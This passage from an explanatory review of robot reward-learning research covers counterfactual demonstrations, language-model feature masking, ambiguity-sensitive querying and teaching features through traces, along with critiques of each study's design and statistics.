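A person can also say what matters while showing a robot what to do. *Masked IRL* (Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues, 2025; a different Hwang) studies this with a robot arm that carries a coffee mug past a table, a laptop and a person. (IRL stands for inverse reinforcement learning, which means inferring a reward from demonstrations.) Nineteen numbers describe the scene. Given the instruction "Stay away from the laptop", a language model marks the numbers that matter, here the positions of the laptop and the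 robot's hand. During training, the learner adds random noise to each unmarked number in turn and is penalized if its reward changes. Each test contrasts the real scene with one in which a single number is altered, and the learner assumes the answer is "no difference". Deleting the unmarked numbers outright worked badly when the language model had marked the wrong ones.

The language model chose its marks using common sense as well as the person's words, since she never mentioned the robot's hand. With clear instructions, it marked every number that mattered and some that didn't, so 79% of its marks were correct. With vague instructions such as "Stay away", only 53% were correct. The researchers then had a second language model compare the demonstration with the shortest path between the same two points and infer which object the person had been avoiding. Its candidate instructions included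 the right one 76% of the time, and the share of correct marks rose to 71%. But the first model still missed 12% of the numbers that mattered. Missing a number is the more serious error because it teaches the learner to ignore something the person cares about, while an unnecessary mark only leaves the learner able to rely on a spurious correlate.

In simulation, the method needed up to 4.7 times fewer demonstrations than a learner that took the instruction as an extra input. On a real arm, the gap between its chosen paths and the best ones was 45% smaller than that learner's. The 1,200 real demonstrations came from two experts who guided the arm by hand, following preferences the researchers had specified, so in this study too nobody was expressing a dislike of their own.

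## Counterfactual demonstrations after a robot fails

An instruction such as "Stay away from the laptop" works when the person knows what the robot got wrong. Often she doesn't. A robot that crashes on its way to a mug may have reacted to the mug, the table or the light, and she can't tell which from watching the crash. Peng, Netanyahu and colleagues (2023), in *Diagnosis, Feedback, Adaptation*, proposed that the robot should find out by trying its own behaviour in edited versions of the scene, and then ask the person about the one feature that made the difference. (Andi Peng, the lead author, also led the mushroom study.)

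### The glass mug

In the paper's example, an owner asks her new robot to fetch her mug, and it crashes into the coffee table. The robot had practised on ceramic and metal mugs in the factory, but hers is glass. The robot runs on a policy, a program that turns camera images into movements. A policy can behave unpredictably when an image differs from the ones it learned from.

Writing a new reward takes an expert, and demonstrating with one mug after another would take the owner far too long. "I don't want to have to demonstrate with 30,000 mugs," Peng says in *A faster way to teach a robot*, an article from MIT's department of electrical engineering and computer science.

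Data augmentation takes less work. A program takes one demonstration, edits the images so that the mug is ceramic, steel or bright blue, keeps the movements the same, and trains the policy on every version. The policy learns to make the same movements whatever the mug's material or color. Deciding which features to vary is hard because the manufacturer doesn't know which features matter to each owner. Most owners would want the robot to treat a glass mug like a ceramic one, but an owner who considers the glass one a cup may want the robot to leave it alone when she asks for a mug.

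### Searching for the smallest edit

The owner first demonstrates, once, how to fetch the glass mug. The system has a list of the scene's features, such as the mug's material and the table's colour, and an editor that can change any of them in the image. It runs the policy in one edited scene after another and looks for

the edit that changes the fewest features, such that |a_t(edited) − a_t(demo)| < ε at every step t

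Here a_t(edited) is the policy's movement at step t in the edited scene, a_t(demo) is the owner's movement at the same step, and ε is a tolerance. Suppose the owner moved the robot's arm forward by 10, 10 and 5 cm, and the tolerance is 1 cm:

| Scene | Features changed | Policy's steps (cm) | Close enough at every step? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glass mug, oak table (the real scene) | 0 | 10, 2, 0 | No |
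| Glass mug, white table | 1 | 10, 2, 0 | No |
| Ceramic mug, oak table | 1 | 10, 9.5, 5.5 | Yes |
| Ceramic mug, white table | 2 | 10, 10, 5 | Yes |

The system picks the scene with the ceramic mug on the oak table. The last scene matches the demonstration exactly, but a scene only has to match closely enough, and the system chooses the one with the fewest changes among those that do. The policy's run in the chosen scene is the counterfactual demonstration.

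The procedure is the removal test from the vase example, except that the system runs the policy instead of asking the owner. Running a policy several hundred times takes only computing time, so the system can try every feature on its list before it asks her a question.

The test compares movements rather than results, so a scene fails if the policy reaches the ceramic mug by going round the other side of the table, even though the owner would have been satisfied. Peng and colleagues mention that a comparison of whole paths could replace the step-by-step measure. Several edits may also pass, since a metal mug would probably have worked as well, so the system shows the owner both the failed run and the successful one and lets her check the diagnosis.

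### Copying one demonstration many times

The whole procedure runs as follows:

1. The robot tries the task, and the owner says whether it failed.
2. If it failed, she demonstrates the task once, and her demonstration becomes the first item in a new training set.
3. The system searches for the smallest edit after which the policy moves as she did.
4. If it finds one, it shows her the successful run and asks whether the edited feature should matter.
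5. If she says it shouldn't, the system makes a copy of her demonstration for every value of that feature, editing the images and keeping her movements.
6. The policy trains on the set, the robot tries again, and the cycle repeats until she stops reporting a failure.

If she answers that the feature matters, or if no edit passes, the training set holds only her one demonstration.

The copying saves her effort. In the most complex of Peng and colleagues' three simulated worlds, an object could have any of 81 colours and 29 shapes. If she says that colour doesn't matter, one demonstration becomes 81, and if she says that shape doesn't matter either, it becomes 81 × 29 = 2,349.

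Copying also assumes that her movements suit every value of the feature, but they may not, even if she doesn't care which value she gets. She may be equally happy with a glass mug and a paper one, but a grip that suits glass will crush paper. Peng and colleagues allow for this in passing, since their owner's glass mug is similar in size and shape to the ceramic mugs the robot knows. Their simulations mostly avoided the problem because recolouring an object doesn't change how to pick it up.

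### What the robot relied on and what the owner cares about

The edit and the question supply different information. The edit shows which feature the policy relied on, and only her answer shows whether she cares about that feature. Four combinations are possible:

| | She cares about the feature | She doesn't care about it |
|---|---|---|
| The policy relied on it | She says it matters, and the robot learns only from her one demonstration | The system copies her demonstration across all values of the feature |
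| The policy ignored it | The search has nothing to find | Nothing needs fixing |

A robot that learned to fetch apples may ignore an orange when its owner asks for fruit. Changing the orange to an apple makes the robot act as she demonstrated. That edit would be the same whether she eats any fruit or is allergic to most fruit, so the system can't tell which is true until it asks.

A policy may also rely on something that makes no sense to a person. *Realistic Counterfactual Explanations for Machine Learning-Controlled Mobile Robots using 2D LiDAR* (2025) generated edits to the laser readings of a small physical robot on wheels to find out what would change its actions. In one scene the policy chose to reverse to the left, and one edit that would make it drive forward added more obstacles in front of it. The researchers remark that this doesn't seem logical. The edit still correctly shows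 what that policy responds to, but nobody should take it as advice on when a robot ought to drive forward.

The lower left cell of the table matters most for side effects. Suppose a robot drives through a vase because its policy doesn't respond to vases, and the owner demonstrates a path around it. The system can make the vase blue, make it taller or remove it, but the robot will still drive straight on. No edit makes the robot follow the owner's path, so the system never asks her about vases, and the robot has only one demonstration to learn from.

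The search can succeed if the policy already avoids something else, such as chairs. Replacing the vase with a chair makes the robot take the detour. The system then asks whether the difference between a vase and a chair should matter. She says no, and the system copies the detour to every kind of object on its list. If a doormat is on the list, the robot will learn to drive round doormats. The method therefore works well when a robot reacts to something it should ignore, but poorly when it ignores something it should react to.

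Earlier versions of the project also distinguished agents that fail because they have the wrong goal from agents that fail because they don't know how to reach the right one. *Fast Adaptation via Human Diagnosis of Task Distribution Shift*, a workshop paper, makes this distinction, and Peng's (2023) thesis, *Leveraging Humans to Detect and Fix Representation Misalignment*, makes a similar one. A robot that stops in front of a glass mug may not recognise it as a mug, or may recognise it but not know how to pick it up. Changing the glass to ceramic fixes either problem, so a successful edit identifies the feature but not the kind of failure.

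### The pilot

Peng and colleagues tested the method in three simulated worlds. In the simplest, an agent had 20 steps to reach a coloured goal. In a grid of rooms, it had 35 steps to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. In the third, called VIMA, a robot arm picked up an object and placed it on another. Each policy for the two simpler worlds was trained on ten demonstrations and failed when the researchers changed an object's colour or shape, added a distracting object, or moved something.

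A pilot in VIMA tested whether people needed help identifying the relevant features. Five people, given five tasks each, tried to name those features without seeing any edited scenes, and none picked the right set more often than expected by chance.

Two of the five listed too many features. When told to pick up the flower and put it on the pan, they included the colours of both objects as well as their shapes, because they weren't sure how colour would affect the robot. The other three listed too few. When told to put the object on the blue pan, they chose the target's colour but not its shape, because they were looking at a pan and didn't consider that the robot might later encounter a blue bowl.

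Peng and colleagues present the pilot as evidence that people can't diagnose a robot's failure unaided, but they scored answers by whether people picked the features that mattered to the task, which is a question about the goal rather than the failure. The mistakes suggest that participants also mixed up the two questions, since those who listed too many features were worrying about what the robot would respond to. With five participants, the pilot can't settle much, but it is a reason to doubt that a learner can ask "Which features matter?" and treat the reply as complete.

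### Twenty people and twelve tasks each

For the main study, Peng and colleagues recruited 20 people aged 18 to 35, in person at MIT. Only a tenth had worked with machine learning. After being introduced to the worlds and their features, each person saw 12 failures, three in each of the simpler worlds and six in VIMA. The failures were caused by a changed object, a new distracting object, or something outside the list of features, such as an object in a new place.

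Participants named the feature and value they thought had caused the failure, or answered that none on the list had, and said whether that feature should matter for the goal. They had seen only the failed run in the comparison condition, and had also seen the counterfactual demonstration in the experimental condition. Across 240 responses, people who had seen the counterfactual demonstration named the right cause significantly more often in all three worlds (p < 0.001 in each). The improvement was largest in VIMA, which had by far the most features and values to choose from.

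In MIT EECS's account, Peng says that "humans are so good at this type of counterfactual reasoning," but the task may have required less reasoning than that suggests. Somebody who watches a robot fail with a glass mug and then succeed with a ceramic one can find the cause by comparing the two scenes. When the cause was not on the list, the search produced no counterfactual demonstration, which strongly hinted that the answer was "none".

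The system also doesn't need this answer, because it has already found the feature by its own search before it shows the owner a successful run. It lacks only her view of whether the feature should matter, so the study's headline comparison measures something the algorithm could mostly do without. The comparison does show that people understand what they are looking at, which is necessary for their view to be useful.

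The design of the study is unclear too. Peng and colleagues call it between-subject, meaning that different people took part in each condition, but they describe showing each participant the failure, taking an answer, "next" showing the counterfactual demonstration, and repeating the questions. That is a within-subject design, and some of the improvement could come from answering the same question a second time. They used a chi-squared test, which treats every answer as independent, although answers from the same person are not. A difference this clear would probably survive a better test, but the p-values make it look more certain than it is.

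### Rejecting an edit that matters

Varying the goals gave the result most relevant to what people care about. For half of the tasks with a changed or distracting object, the researchers made the goal broad, such as "go to any goal", so that colour was irrelevant. For the other half, they made it specific, such as "go to the yellow goal". When the feature mattered, people correctly rejected the counterfactual demonstration as invalid for their goal 79% of the time. Their answers differed significantly between the two kinds of goal (p < 0.001), so they weren't just approving every edit.

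If the halves were equal, each participant judged four features that mattered, giving 80 answers, and 63 right answers out of 80 rounds to 79%. If only half of the participants had seen counterfactual demonstrations, there would have been 40 such answers, and no whole number out of 40 rounds to 79%. This slightly favours the within-subject reading.

The other 21% are harmful mistakes, because the system copies demonstrations based on them. Suppose half of the features the search finds matter to the owner, and she correctly dismisses nine in ten of those that don't. Then 0.21 / (0.21 + 0.90), or 19%, of her dismissals are wrong. A wrong dismissal of colour in VIMA adds 80 demonstrations that teach the robot to ignore a colour she had asked for. Like the question-asking robot of Zhang and colleagues, the algorithm treats her answer as certain. It could instead show her a different edited scene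 to confirm a dismissal before copying anything.

The 79% may also overstate how well people would do at home, because the researchers supplied the preferences, as in the mushroom study, and the sentence "go to the yellow goal" already names the feature that matters. But the figure may be too low, because an owner cares about the outcome and knows her own kitchen, while the participants were judging coloured squares.

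### What the retraining measured

Peng and colleagues then retrained the policies and tested each on ten new tasks with the same goal. They chose which feature to copy across in four ways: at random, as accurately as people had without counterfactual demonstrations, as accurately as people had with them, and perfectly. Policies retrained with more accurate feedback performed better for the same number of demonstrations.

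Better answers were almost certain to lead to better policies in this comparison. The researchers didn't retrain any policy on a particular person's answers. They made copies of demonstrations that varied the correct feature as often as people in that condition had been right, and a random feature otherwise. If, hypothetically, a policy succeeds on 90% of new tasks when the copies vary the correct feature and on 40% when they vary a random one, people who are right half of the time produce an average of 65%, and people who are right 80% of the time produce 80%. Better answers must lead to higher success as long as the correct feature is more useful than a random one. The comparison does establish that the choice of feature matters, and that varying everything at random is a poor substitute for knowing which feature to vary.

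The retraining also covered only cases in which the feature was irrelevant, so the comparison doesn't measure the harm done when a person wrongly says that a feature doesn't matter.

A program, which the paper calls an oracle, supplied the demonstrations in place of participants. This affects the search because an edit passes only if the policy's movements stay within the tolerance of the demonstration at every step. A program can move much as the policy would, but a person guiding a robot arm pauses, overshoots and takes her own route. If her movements differ enough from the policy's, no edit will pass and the system will wrongly conclude that the cause isn't on its list. A wider tolerance would help, but it would also let through edits that don't fix the fault. The study therefore can't show how much effort the method would save an owner, although both the paper and the university's account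 list that as a benefit.

### Hundreds of edits, and an editor to make them

Peng and colleagues searched by brute force. With four objects in a VIMA scene, each with 29 possible shapes and 81 possible colours, there are a manageable 4 × (28 + 80) = 432 ways to change one feature. There are about 79,000 ways to change two, which the system would have to try whenever no single change is enough, for instance if both the glass mug and the cat beside it were new to the robot. The researchers shortened the search by first checking whether an object's presence affected the behaviour, and then trying its colours and shapes only if it did. They suggest learning from earlier tasks which features tend to cause failures. They also had privileged information about the order of the objects, which a robot in a house wouldn't have.

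The method needs a list of features, as any feature query does, and an editor that can change one feature without altering the others. Both are readily available in a simulator, because the program that draws the scene already stores each object's colour. Neither is available in a real, cluttered kitchen, and in 2023 Peng and colleagues could only point to encouraging progress in image editing.

Robotics researchers have since used such editors to test and train robots. *Predictive Red Teaming* (2025) edits a robot's camera images with a generative model to predict which changes in its surroundings will make its policy fail, and checked the approach in more than 500 trials. It reports that some kinds of edit still look unrealistic, and that the approach can't handle anything the camera doesn't show. For example, a full mug and an empty one may look alike from the side, so editing the picture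 wouldn't reveal that the mug's weight caused the failure. *RoboCurate* (2026) uses an image model to redraw the table and background of a real scene, keeping the viewpoint and the robot's hands, to produce more varied training data.

A language model can also supply the list of features. In *Creative Robot Tool Use by Counterfactual Reasoning* (2026), a robot must determine whether an unfamiliar object could serve as a tool. ChatGPT-5.2 looks at a picture of the task and proposes features that might affect success, an editor generates versions of the object with those features changed, and the robot tries them in simulation to find which features cause success. This method could produce the list that Peng and colleagues had to assume. But a language model proposes features that make sense for the task, and a policy may be relying on one that doesn't, as in the case of the robot that would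 drive forward into more obstacles.

### Blue or green, but not red

With a single yes or no about a feature, a person can say only that the value she demonstrated is required or that any value is acceptable. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that people may want something in between, such as blue or green but not red. With four colours, one of them already demonstrated, there are eight possible sets of acceptable colours, and a yes or no can express only two of them.

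The over-generalisation starts with the question. If the owner agrees that the robot should treat glass like ceramic, the system concludes that she is indifferent to all materials, though she has compared only two. Asking about each value separately would avoid this, but it would take three more questions for four colours and 80 for the 81 colours in VIMA. Peng and colleagues suggest better visual interfaces. For example, an owner could cross out the mugs on a sheet that she wouldn't accept, which would also have helped the pilot participants who forgot that a pan could be a bowl. A robot that already suspects a particular feature can also name the feature and ask her for a demonstration about it.

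### The same edits without the question

Recent work still edits and copies demonstrations, but mostly leaves designers or other models to judge what is relevant. The closest counterpart is *It's Not Just More Demos* (D'urso, Roy and colleagues, 2026), which works with policies that succeed in ordinary conditions but fail when the lighting, the background or the surrounding objects change. In simulation, a policy that transferred a cube between two arms succeeded 96% of the time in the original scene and 30% on average across 22 altered ones. The success rate of a policy for stacking cubes fell from 90% to 32%, and it never succeeded when irrelevant objects lay near the target.

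D'urso and colleagues reverse the search. Peng's system looks for an edit that makes a failing policy act correctly, while theirs looks for edits that disturb a working one. They show the policy the same moment twice, once as it was and once edited, and measure how far its chosen movement shifts:

drift = average over the sampled steps of the distance between (movement in the edited scene) and (movement in the original scene)

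A large drift marks a change that the policy wrongly responds to. Because the examples with the largest drift may all show the same fault, the researchers pick 20 to 30 that cover different kinds of wrong response, pair the edited images with the original expert's movements, and retrain the policy. The retrained policy did substantially better than one retrained on the same number of random examples. The results are averages over three training runs, the researchers claim no statistical significance, and they ran the experiments only in simulation.

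The method needs no person after the original demonstrations, because the designers decide beforehand which changes are irrelevant. That is reasonable for a shadow on a workbench, but it doesn't work when only the owner knows whether a mug counts as a cup. D'urso and colleagues also point out that even a shadow can be irrelevant at one moment and useful at another, since it can show how an object is positioned. Similarly, a robot could still need a feature that its owner has truthfully dismissed.

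*PRIMT* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), which cites Peng's paper, edits the behaviour instead of the scene. Once one of two recorded runs is clearly better, a language model answers the question "What minimal change would make this trajectory less preferred?" and rewrites the decisive steps. The reward model then has to score the original higher at those steps and the same everywhere else, which makes the pair a one-feature contrast, with the difference confined to those steps. But the preferences also come from AI models, because the system is meant to do without human annotators. In *RoboCoEvo* (2026), an AI agent takes over the repair. It varies a failed scene in a simulator so that the same kind of failure remains, collects corrective examples and retrains the policy.

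*Mulligan* (2026) uses "counterfactual demonstration" in a second sense, to mean a demonstration that a human operator gives from the exact starting position in which the robot has just failed. This corresponds to the demonstration that begins Peng's procedure, not to the run in the edited scene. In *Mulligan*, the operator chooses whether to record one after a failure, because each one requires doing the whole task. Peng's procedure requests one after every failure, so an owner whose robot failed often would spend more time demonstrating than answering questions.

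## Asking for demonstrations about one named feature

When a robot asks for a demonstration after a failure, the owner usually has to guess what it needs to see. The robot could instead name the feature it is unsure about. Merker, Walker and Bobu tested this in *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) with a robot arm and a method they call Ambiguity-Sensitive Querying (ASQ).

In their example, a person teaches a robot to carry a cup of coffee across a cluttered table by guiding its arm. She concentrates on keeping the cup upright and avoiding collisions, and the cup passes the laptop at a different distance each time. Afterwards the robot keeps the cup upright but carries it uncomfortably close to the laptop. Her demonstrations look the same whether she doesn't mind coffee near her laptop or does mind but had too much else to think about.

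### A rationality parameter for each feature

Most methods for learning from demonstrations would conclude that she doesn't mind, because they treat inconsistent behaviour as a sign that a feature matters little. They also use a single rationality parameter for everything a person does. Merker and colleagues give each feature its own:

P(demonstration) is proportional to exp(β₁ × w₁ × f₁ + β₂ × w₂ × f₂ + …)

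Here f is the feature's value summed over the demonstration, w is how much the person cares about the feature, and β is how consistently she attended to it.

The formula contains β and w only as a product, so demonstrations from a person who neglects an important feature look the same as those from a person who hardly cares about it. Careless answers can hide a strong preference in a comparison in the same way. If β is zero, every value of w fits the demonstrations equally well, so more demonstrations of the same kind can't help determine w.

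A person can neglect a feature without being careless, because the feature may be physically hard to control or the laptop may be so far to one side that no sensible path comes near it.

### Finding what the person neglected

ASQ first measures how much each feature varies across demonstrations. If a person is trying to stay away from the laptop, her distances from it should cluster, and if she isn't, they should spread out. But a spread that is large for the tilt of a cup may be normal for its distance from a laptop, so the robot needs a reference for each feature. Merker and colleagues produce one by simulating people who attend to some features and ignore the rest, in every possible combination. They repeatedly draw ten demonstrations from each simulated person and record the variance of every feature, which shows what to expect when a person attends to a feature and when she doesn't.

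Suppose the observed variance in laptop distance is eight times as likely if she ignored the laptop as if she attended to it. With even prior odds, the probability that she neglected it is 8/9, or 89%. Suppose also that the variance in the cup's tilt is twenty times as likely if she attended to the tilt as if she neglected it. The probability that she neglected the tilt is then 1/21, or about 5%. ASQ compares all possible sets of neglected features and picks the most probable one. It treats the variances as independent, although Merker and colleagues acknowledge that features are often correlated. For example, somebody who keeps far from the laptop may have to pass closer to the person beside the table.

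### Using a language model as a filter

A feature that nobody cares about will also vary widely. If the table holds an apple, a bowl, a fork and a marker pen, the cup's distance from each will vary just as its distance from a neglected laptop does. A robot that asked about all of them would waste the person's time and have to compare many more sets of neglected features, 256 for eight features instead of 16 for four.

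Merker and colleagues therefore had a language model, GPT-5.2, filter the list first. They described the task and asked, one feature at a time, whether a typical person would consider the feature necessary. They told it to answer yes only if ignoring the feature would commonly lead to a clearly undesirable outcome, and no if this was unclear.

The filter adds common sense that the demonstrations lack, but its answer describes a typical person. If the bowl is an heirloom, the robot will drop it from the list and never ask about it. The instruction to answer no in doubtful cases makes this more likely. The question-asking robot of Zhang and colleagues instead treats every unknown feature as locked, which is slower but safer for the bowl. The test of the filter was also fairly easy, because the description mentioned a fragile cup at risk of slipping and a human right next to the table, which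 hinted at two of the four features the model was supposed to keep. The language model in the *Masked IRL* study did miss some of what mattered.

### Naming the feature and weighting the demonstrations

Once ASQ has picked a feature, the robot says, for example, "I am uncertain how to handle distance to the laptop," and asks for a few more demonstrations that focus on that feature.

Adding the new demonstrations to the old ones would lose most of the information they provide. The learning method finds weights under which the robot's likely paths would have the same average feature values as the demonstrations. Suppose the cup passed the laptop at an average of 30 cm in ten old demonstrations and 50 cm in three new ones. The average over all thirteen is about 35 cm, so the learned weights would reflect only a weak preference for keeping the cup away from the laptop.

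ASQ instead gives the laptop a low β in the old demonstrations and a high β in the new ones, and does the reverse for every other feature. The laptop's weight then comes almost entirely from the three new demonstrations, and the other weights come from the ten old ones. This also preserves what the robot has already learned. If she lets the cup tilt a little while concentrating on the laptop, the robot's estimate of how much she cares about spills barely changes.

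In simulation, a program gave ten demonstrations that neglected one or two of four features, then up to five that focused on the feature the robot asked about. ASQ generally recovered the true reward faster than asking about randomly chosen features, and came close to a robot that knew which features the program had neglected. Its lead depended on which features were neglected. When the program had neglected only the cup's height above the table, the learned reward was already good at the start, because paths that did well on the other three features also happened to stay low. The neglected features always mattered to the true reward, so the simulation did not test ASQ on a relevant feature that the person was indifferent to.

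### Twelve people and a coffee mug

Merker and colleagues then recruited 12 people to guide a real robot arm as it carried a mug to the edge of a table. They told the participants that the mug should stay upright, close to the table, away from electronics and away from people, and repeated these four goals before each condition. Each participant worked under three conditions:

- **Unguided**: the robot simply asked for a demonstration.
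- **Rollout**: the robot first moved the mug in the way it currently thought best, and then asked.
- **Explanation**: the robot named the feature it was uncertain about, and then asked.

Under each condition, participants gave three demonstrations for a task in which the neglected feature was distance to a person and three for a task in which it was distance to the laptop, for a total of 216 demonstrations. The learner combined each set of three with a fixed set of initial demonstrations. The researchers then measured how much the new demonstrations improved the paths chosen using the learned reward.

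| Condition | Change in reward | Workload score | Preferred by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unguided | −0.018 | 28.1 | 2 people |
| Rollout | −0.016 | 28.3 | 5 people |
| Explanation | +0.021 | 25.6 | 5 people |

Only the explanation led to an improvement, and it did significantly better than each of the other conditions (p < 0.001). Without it, three extra demonstrations made the learned reward slightly worse. All the changes were small. The scale runs from the worst path in the test set to the best, so 0.021 is about 2% of that range.

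People who watched the robot in the rollout condition frequently misidentified the neglected feature, much as participants in Peng and colleagues' pilot struggled to identify the features that mattered. Even so, five of the twelve participants liked this condition best. One said that seeing the robot's chosen path made it easier to spot and correct flaws. Those who preferred the explanation liked knowing where to direct their effort, while one who preferred no guidance found that a named feature made them think harder about what to show.

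Merker and colleagues had expected the explanation to lower workload, but workload did not differ significantly between the conditions. People guided the same arm through the same movement the same number of times, whatever the robot had told them. The researchers suggest that the benefit would show up as fewer demonstrations, which the study couldn't test because it fixed the number.

### Where the improvement came from

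The main comparison changed two things at once, because the learner applied ASQ's weighting only to demonstrations that followed an explanation. Merker and colleagues checked what each contributed. Without the weighting, demonstrations given after an explanation changed the reward by −0.017, no better than the unguided ones. With the weighting applied in all three conditions, the explanation condition still did best, but the differences were no longer significant (p ≥ 0.183).

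Most of the measured gain therefore came from how the learner used the demonstrations rather than from better demonstrations. The average values of the named features barely changed. Distance to the person averaged 0.418 after an explanation and 0.412 without guidance, and distance to the laptop averaged 0.380 and 0.378. With 12 participants, the study could have missed a modest real difference.

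Merker and colleagues argue that the weighting is justified only after an explanation, because otherwise the robot can't tell what the person was attending to. In this study the robot could have guessed safely, since everybody had just heard that the mug should stay away from people and electronics. At home, without that reminder, an owner who neglected the laptop once would probably neglect it again, and a robot that weighted her new demonstrations as if she had attended to it would infer that she doesn't mind the mug being near it. The reminders therefore probably made the explanation look less useful than it would be at home.

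The design also made the task easier for the robot because the explanation always named the right feature, so no participant experienced an error in the variance test. If the robot had mistakenly asked about the cup's tilt, it would have discounted the old demonstrations' good evidence about tilt and kept relying on their poor evidence about the laptop.

The study also could not test whether ASQ tells neglect from indifference, the problem it was meant to solve, because participants had heard all four goals and so were not free to be indifferent to the laptop. In principle, if an indifferent owner gives the laptop her full attention and still passes it at all sorts of distances, the learner should give it a weight near zero. But an owner who hears that the robot is uncertain about the laptop may steer around it just to be helpful. Chance could also mislead the learner, since an owner who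 is equally likely to pass close to the laptop or far from it will keep her distance in all three demonstrations one time in eight.

As a simple remedy, Merker and colleagues suggest that the robot first ask whether the feature matters and request demonstrations only if it does. A "no" to this feature query would spare the owner three demonstrations of about 16 seconds each.

The explanation was also ambiguous. Some participants took "distance to the laptop" as a request to show a safe working distance, and moved closer to it than they had in the other conditions. Others kept as far away as they could. In the task about the person, the standard deviation of participants' average distances rose from 0.022 without guidance to 0.099 after an explanation. Naming a feature directs people's attention to it, but doesn't show them what the robot got wrong. Merker and colleagues propose adding pictures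 of the intended behaviour. A counterfactual demonstration would serve a similar purpose by showing the person the robot acting differently.

### Asking for a choice instead

By October 2026 the same researchers had their robot ask the person to compare two movements instead of giving another demonstration. In *Asking Smarter Questions*, Merker and colleagues explain that another demonstration puts the burden on someone who has already struggled to show the feature.

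The method starts these questions from a corrected estimate of the person's preferences. It keeps what the demonstrations showed about the features she attended to, discards what they seemed to show about the ones she neglected, and assumes a weight near zero for features the language model rates as irrelevant. The remaining uncertainty is then in the neglected features, so a rule that picks the most informative question will choose pairs that differ in those features. In simulation, when the person answered only a few questions, this did up to 30.8% better than a standard method that relied on the demonstrations throughout.

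The language model's judgement is less absolute here than in ASQ. The higher the probability it gives that a feature is irrelevant, the closer to zero the robot keeps that feature's weight. But the method assumes that she attends only to the features the robot names, so her answers to those questions can't correct the robot about the heirloom bowl, even if she was clearly thinking of it.

### Teaching a feature the robot lacks

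A robot can name only features that it has. If it knows about the cup's tilt and its height above the table but has no measure of distance from the laptop, it can't say that it is unsure about the laptop. Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues (2021), in *Feature Expansive Reward Learning*, developed a way for a person to add the missing feature. (Andreea Bobu later co-wrote the two papers by Merker.)

The process starts when the person pushes the moving arm away from the laptop. The robot works out how her push changed the features it knows, and then how small a push could have changed them by the same amount. Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues (2022), in *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features*, an extended version of the work, give the formula:

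confidence is proportional to 1 / (|her push|² − |smallest equivalent push|²)

Suppose she pushes sideways with a force of 10, which also lowers the cup slightly, and a downward push of 2 would have lowered it just as much. The difference between the squared forces is 100 − 4 = 96, so confidence is low. If she had been trying to lower the cup, she might have pushed with a force of 10 where 9.8 would have been enough. The difference would then be about 4, and confidence about 24 times higher. An inefficient push suggests that she was trying to change something the robot has no feature for. When confidence falls below a threshold, the robot asks her to teach it a new feature. Robots in earlier work could detect that a feature was missing, but could only ignore the push or stop the task.

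The confidence is the rationality parameter, interpreted differently. A low value usually means that the person answers carelessly, but here the robot takes it to mean that its list of features is incomplete. The robot can't tell from one push which explanation is right, so it may ask for a new feature when the person merely slipped.

### From a movement to a feature

To teach the feature, the person gives several feature traces. In each one, she places the robot's hand where the feature is strongest, such as directly above the laptop, and guides it away until she is comfortable with the distance. The method assumes that the feature never increases along a trace.

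A trace gives comparisons between positions, because every earlier position should have a higher value than every later one. She therefore doesn't have to rate individual positions, which would be tiring and which people do unreliably. A trace of 30 positions gives 30 × 29 / 2 = 435 comparisons, and ten traces of that length give 4,350. A small neural network learns to assign each position a value that fits these comparisons, using the noisy-choice formula with the feature's value in place of the reward. The formula allows for errors, such as the hand briefly moving back towards the laptop.

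The ordering alone would let the network score one trace from 5 down to 3 and another from 2 down to 1. A second set of comparisons therefore trains it to give all starting points the same value and all end points the same value. Ten traces yield only 90 of these comparisons, so the researchers repeated them and gave them extra weight to keep the ordering comparisons from outweighing them. If a trace starts or ends at an intermediate level of the feature, the person can say how strong the feature is there.

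The robot then adds the feature to its list with a weight of zero, goes back to the original push and adjusts the weight to fit it. The robot learns from the push that she cares about something, and from the traces what it is. ASQ has a harder task because nothing signals that anyone cares about a neglected feature. Bobu and colleagues assume that a person who has just corrected the robot knows what she was correcting. She only has to know her own objection, which is easier than diagnosing the robot's failure.

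A trace changes more than one feature, however. As the hand moves away from the laptop, it also moves nearer to something else, and every joint of the arm changes position. If she always moved it to the left, the network could learn "left" instead of "away from the laptop". Varying the direction and starting height separates the two, so the network learns far more from ten different traces than from one trace repeated ten times.

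Even careful traces left some spurious correlates in place. In the 2021 paper, Bobu and colleagues found it surprisingly difficult to train the network on both the positions of the robot's joints and the orientation of its hand, because the two are correlated. They had to use one or the other. An automatic rule that chose whichever version better predicted unseen traces was right about 85% of the time. The network learned one feature, which discouraged passing between two objects, only roughly when its input was 27 numbers describing the scene, but in fine detail when its input was only the nine that mattered.

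### Results on the arm and with users

Bobu and colleagues (2021) themselves taught a real robot arm six features, then tested what it had learned on 10,000 positions, many of them far from any trace. Simple features, such as distance from the table or the laptop, needed only about four traces, while more complex ones, such as staying further from a person's front than from their side, needed more.

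They then compared their method with a neural network that learned the whole reward from demonstrations. Each method started with two features and lacked a third. Although the network received more data, the rewards learned with traces were closer to the true reward at every amount of data tested. In the 2022 version, where the robot started with no features, traces again did better when the reward combined two or three features. For a reward that depended only on height above the table, the network did as well given enough data.

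The user study, published in 2021, took place online because of the pandemic. Twelve people, all with a technical background, dragged a simulated arm with a mouse to give ten traces for each of three features. The features they taught were much closer to the experts' features than to random ones and did not differ significantly from the experts' (p = 0.096), though a larger study might well have found a difference. The best teachers were also more confident that the robot had learned correctly, even before they saw the result. In the study by Morris and colleagues, by contrast, people's confidence in their own insight did not predict their accuracy.

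When only one feature was missing, rewards built with the users' versions of it were better than those the network learned from expert demonstrations on the real arm. The 2022 paper found no reliable advantage when the robot had to build a whole reward from three features taught by novices, presumably because errors in the features added up. The novices were also at a disadvantage because they were working in a simulator with a mouse. Bobu and colleagues suggest that a robot could check a new feature before accepting it, by testing whether it explains the original push or by showing the person what it has learned.

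As in ASQ's study, the researchers told participants what to teach, so nobody had to express their own dislikes through traces. Some dislikes would be difficult to convey this way. Bobu and colleagues mention abstract features, such as comfort, and features that change abruptly. Breakage is abrupt because no arm movement takes a vase gradually from broken to whole. An owner could use traces to teach a robot to keep away from vases, but not to recognise a broken one.

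Since then, language models have made it easier to produce a list of features. In their 2026 papers, Merker and colleagues mention features that designers write, that a robot learns from people, and that a language model proposes, and they assume the robot already has a list from one of these sources. A language model can suggest distance from the laptop without anyone giving a trace. But somebody has to tell it about a feature that matters in only one house, such as the corner where the dog sleeps.

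## Pairs of texts that differ in one attribute

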